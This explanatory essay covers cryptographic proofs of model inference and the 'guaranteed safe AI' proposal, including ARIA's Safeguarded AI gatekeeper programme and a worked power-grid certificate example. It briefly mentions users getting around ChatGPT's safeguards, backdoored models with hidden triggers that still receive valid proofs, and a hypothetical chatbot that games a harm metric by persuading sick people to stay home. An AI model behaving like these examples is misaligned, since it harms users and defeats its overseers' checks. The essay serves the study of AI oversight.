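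Most of the computation in running a language model is matrix multiplication, and a product is easier to check than to compute. To test whether A·B equals C, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A·(B·r) with C·r. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. Proof systems for inference can use sum-check for a similar purpose, but they need additional methods for operations such as ReLU and for keeping the weights secret.

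A customer doesn't want to exchange messages with the company for every output. The *Fiat–Shamir transformation* lets the company produce the whole proof by itself, and anyone can check it later. It replaces the verifier's random choices with a cryptographic hash of all the messages so far, which the prover can't predict or control. The hash has to include every relevant value. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues cite a published description that left some out, which made several implementations vulnerable.

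Researchers shortened such proofs by combining sum-check with cryptographic fingerprints, as ZKProof (2020) explains. These short proofs have weaker soundness. *VRMaaS* (2026), which proposes a service for certifying the scores that one model gives to another's outputs, makes the usual distinction between a *proof* in the strict sense, which is sound against any prover, and an *argument*, which is sound only against provers with realistic computing power.

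In 2022 Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues concluded in *State of the Art Report* that the overhead of proving limited such systems to fairly small computations. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, although the run itself takes about a second or less. In 2025 Wenjie Qu and colleagues needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a model about a hundred times smaller. Liang and colleagues reported a faster time for 13 billion parameters, but it covers only the main operations. At these speeds, a company could prove occasional, very important outputs, but not every reply from a busy chatbot.

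The proof usually applies to a version of the model with rounded weights, because these proof systems calculate with whole numbers. It also doesn't show that the output meets any specification, as Woodcock and colleagues stress. A model with a hidden trigger would also get valid proofs for the outputs it gives when triggered. If a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 21 is 7, the company can prove that its model gave this answer. The verifier in Amit and colleagues' experiment would reject the answer from any model, because 7 doesn't divide 30.

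## A proposal to require certificates for what AI systems do

A proof that a company ran the stated model covers the computation but not the effects of acting on the output. If the output is a command to a power grid, the claim worth certifying is about how the command affects the grid. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to justify claims of this kind, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power stations already do.

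They consider testing insufficient. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a good test record can go out of date. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely and then meet drivers who have learned to drive more aggressively around such cars.

A "guaranteed safe" system needs three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
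- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can cover a single output, such as one plan, or everything a controller might do. Nobody has to understand how the AI system works. The certificate is a claim of absence, namely that no future the model allows breaks the specification, or that such futures are sufficiently unlikely. It doesn't establish that a plan is the best or the only safe one.

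Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgement of a human panel | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
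| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with physics | Logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated attacks using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
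| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

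They count only verifier levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. A formal proof doesn't need to reach level 10, since people can rely on a short checker instead of reading the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to guarantee control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible, so people could demand a safety proof for each action an AI recommends, even if they can't understand the AI. The argument holds only if the proof checker is sound, and Lean's kernel accepted several false proofs in 2026.

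### One switching plan

Suppose a power station supplies two substations, B and C, each through its own line. A third line links B and C but is normally off. A crew needs four hours to repair the line to C, so an AI controller proposes to switch on the link and then switch off the line to C.

Forecasts put demand at 20–30 megawatts for B and 40–60 for C. The table shows the largest possible flow on each line, in megawatts:

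| Line | Limit | Before | Link on | Line to C off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station to B | 100 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
| Station to C | 80 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| B to C | 70 | 0 | 13 | 60 |

While all three lines are on, power can reach each substation by two routes. If the lines are electrically alike, then under a standard approximation two-thirds of each substation's power flows along its direct line and one-third along the other route. The line to B then carries at most ⅔·30 + ⅓·60 = 40.

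The certificate would state that both substations keep their supply and no line exceeds its limit at any step, for every demand in the forecast range. The checker only needs to test the ends of each range, because the flows are weighted sums of the two demands. It would reject the same two steps in reverse order, because that order would black out C.

Lines can also fail. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives a sample specification that fits this case, requiring less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. During the repair, C loses power if either remaining line fails, whereas neither failure would have affected C before. If each line has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing per hour, the risk over a four-hour repair is at most 8 in 100,000. Adding 1 in 100,000 for the chance that demand falls outside the forecast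 range brings the total to 9 in 100,000, so the plan passes. For a six-hour repair, the total would be 13 in 100,000, and the checker would reject the plan. Adding the risks gives a valid upper limit even if one storm could bring down both lines.

The checker can confirm this sum, but the failure rate comes from measurement. To show with 95% confidence that a line fails less than once in 100,000 hours, the rule of three requires 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years of records for one line. Pooling the records of many lines is faster but assumes that the lines are similar. The demand forecast, line limits and switch positions also come from measurement. If the link's switch reports "on" but is stuck off, the certificate describes a different grid from the real one.

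Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong. They also want a backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state, because operators can't simply turn off the controller of a moving car or a power grid.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme of work on this approach since 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

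Dalrymple planned to build a "gatekeeper". AI models would help experts write the world model and specification, and people would review every change. Other models would search for proofs, and a training program would turn a powerful model into a controller that is easier to verify. The controller would go into service only if a formally verified checker accepted its certificate. The programme aimed to disprove the claims that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that provably safe AI could not compete, and that nobody would use it. Dalrymple later widened the plan to include verifier levels 7 and 8 as well as sound bounds.

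Ammann (2026), in a new *Safeguarded AI* thesis, distinguishes full proofs from a more compact kind of certificate. A full proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable might be too hard to find, but a certificate can be an object whose existence implies stability, such as a Lyapunov function. The checker then only has to test whether that object has the required properties.

Ammann expects this checker to stay small. But if the function is a neural network, testing it requires a neural-network verifier, and the strongest verifiers are large programs that don't produce proofs.

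Much of the programme's early work was theoretical. ARIA lists 22 projects on mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine more teams received funding to work on applications. A supply-chain team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of their processes. A gatekeeper would need such models, but they don't yet certify any decisions.

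In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for developing the gatekeeper's machine-learning components. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

In 2026 Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and ARIA cancelled the next funding round for physical systems such as power grids. The cancellation ended the programme's planned test of the claim that nobody would use provably safe AI. ARIA says rapid progress disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

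The programme has started with cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), divides the work into eight-week cycles. Teams spend six weeks building and verifying software, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for review and choosing the next target. The programme ends in late 2027.

### Models of people and cells

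Engineers have good equations for a power grid, but not for a patient's response to a new drug or a country's response to a new policy. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can allow a whole set of behaviours instead of predicting exactly what people will do. The verifier must then prove safety for every behaviour in the set. For example, a delivery robot's model could allow pedestrians to step in any direction at any moment. But fewer actions can be proved safe as the set grows, and this robot might never be able to cross a busy pavement.

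They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against people would need accurate predictions, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models are too. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a certificate has to cover everything that might happen. The AI's predictions might also come from a model that nobody can audit.

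Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Regulators and the public can then challenge the assumptions, which may still be inaccurate.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Goertzel also doubts that anyone could prove a practical design safe, as opposed to one that needs an impossible amount of computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the physics objection by arguing that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They accept that physics alone isn't enough, since whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends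 on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

### Defining harm

Suppose the specification is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on the details of someone's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it. If the rule were to reduce the number of users who end up in hospital, a chatbot could meet it by persuading sick people to stay at home.

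Learning the specification from people's choices leads to a uniqueness problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, can't identify a single *reward function*, a formula that scores outcomes. If a commuter always takes the shortest route, which passes a bakery, the data fit both a preference for short routes and a preference for bakeries, which would lead to different choices if the bakery moved.

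Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many applications don't need a general definition of harm. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it can't make certain pathogens. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. Engineers can define a collision by the positions of the car and the person, even though nobody can define exactly which pixels make up a pedestrian.

They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. This is a fair defence of the proposal against rival approaches, but it doesn't supply a specification for a general-purpose assistant.

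### From the model to the machine

Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, partly funded by ARIA, shows what it takes to get from a neural network to a claim about a car. Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2·5) = 10 metres to match the other car's speed. If the gap is larger than that and the car brakes at least that hard, it won't hit the car ahead. The safety argument needs three proofs:

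1. The network always brakes hard enough when the gap is larger than the stopping distance.
2. This remains true after converting between the network's scaled numbers and real speeds and distances.
3. Any controller that brakes in this way avoids a collision.

Neural-network verifiers can handle the first proof and proof assistants the third, but connecting them is still difficult. The argument also assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes suddenly, the cars may collide even though the theorem remains true.

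Dalrymple and colleagues respond that the guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1 in 10,000 per hour, this lower bound is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. They suggest certifying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again by then. But somebody also has to estimate ε from evidence.

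Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs for the sensors and chips too, including a proof that they will reveal any tampering.

There is good evidence that proofs can protect real machines. HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break, including software for a crewed helicopter. But proofs about software leave out many attacks, such as those that rely on phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers. ARIA cites an estimate that attacks that don't rely on these methods account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

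### Who pays for the proofs

Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. A company that put this much work into proofs could easily lose to a competitor that skipped them. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of this work has to be done only once, because developers can reuse specifications and verification tools for later systems.

Dalrymple did not expect provably safe AI to be as profitable as unrestricted AI. In a simplified game-theory model, cooperation becomes rational if safe systems make it safe to release superhuman AI within 15 years and, until then, provide more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value. That argument depends on the kind of international agreement that Ammann now considers less likely to come in time.

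AI has since greatly reduced the effort needed to produce proofs. AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) cites the verified version of zlib, which researchers produced using general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving. In its call, ARIA expects teams of only two to four people, with up to £200,000 of computing per eight-week cycle.

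There is less evidence that AI reduces the work of writing specifications. The Fermat agents, and the models that wrote verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Lean, were all given their specifications. Ammann writes that getting specifications right for a real system remains difficult.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases that one version allows and another rules out. For the grid, one version might limit the flows only at the end of the plan, while another limits them at every step and requires both substations to stay supplied throughout. An AI could show the operators that the plan with its two steps reversed passes the first version but blacks out C on the way.
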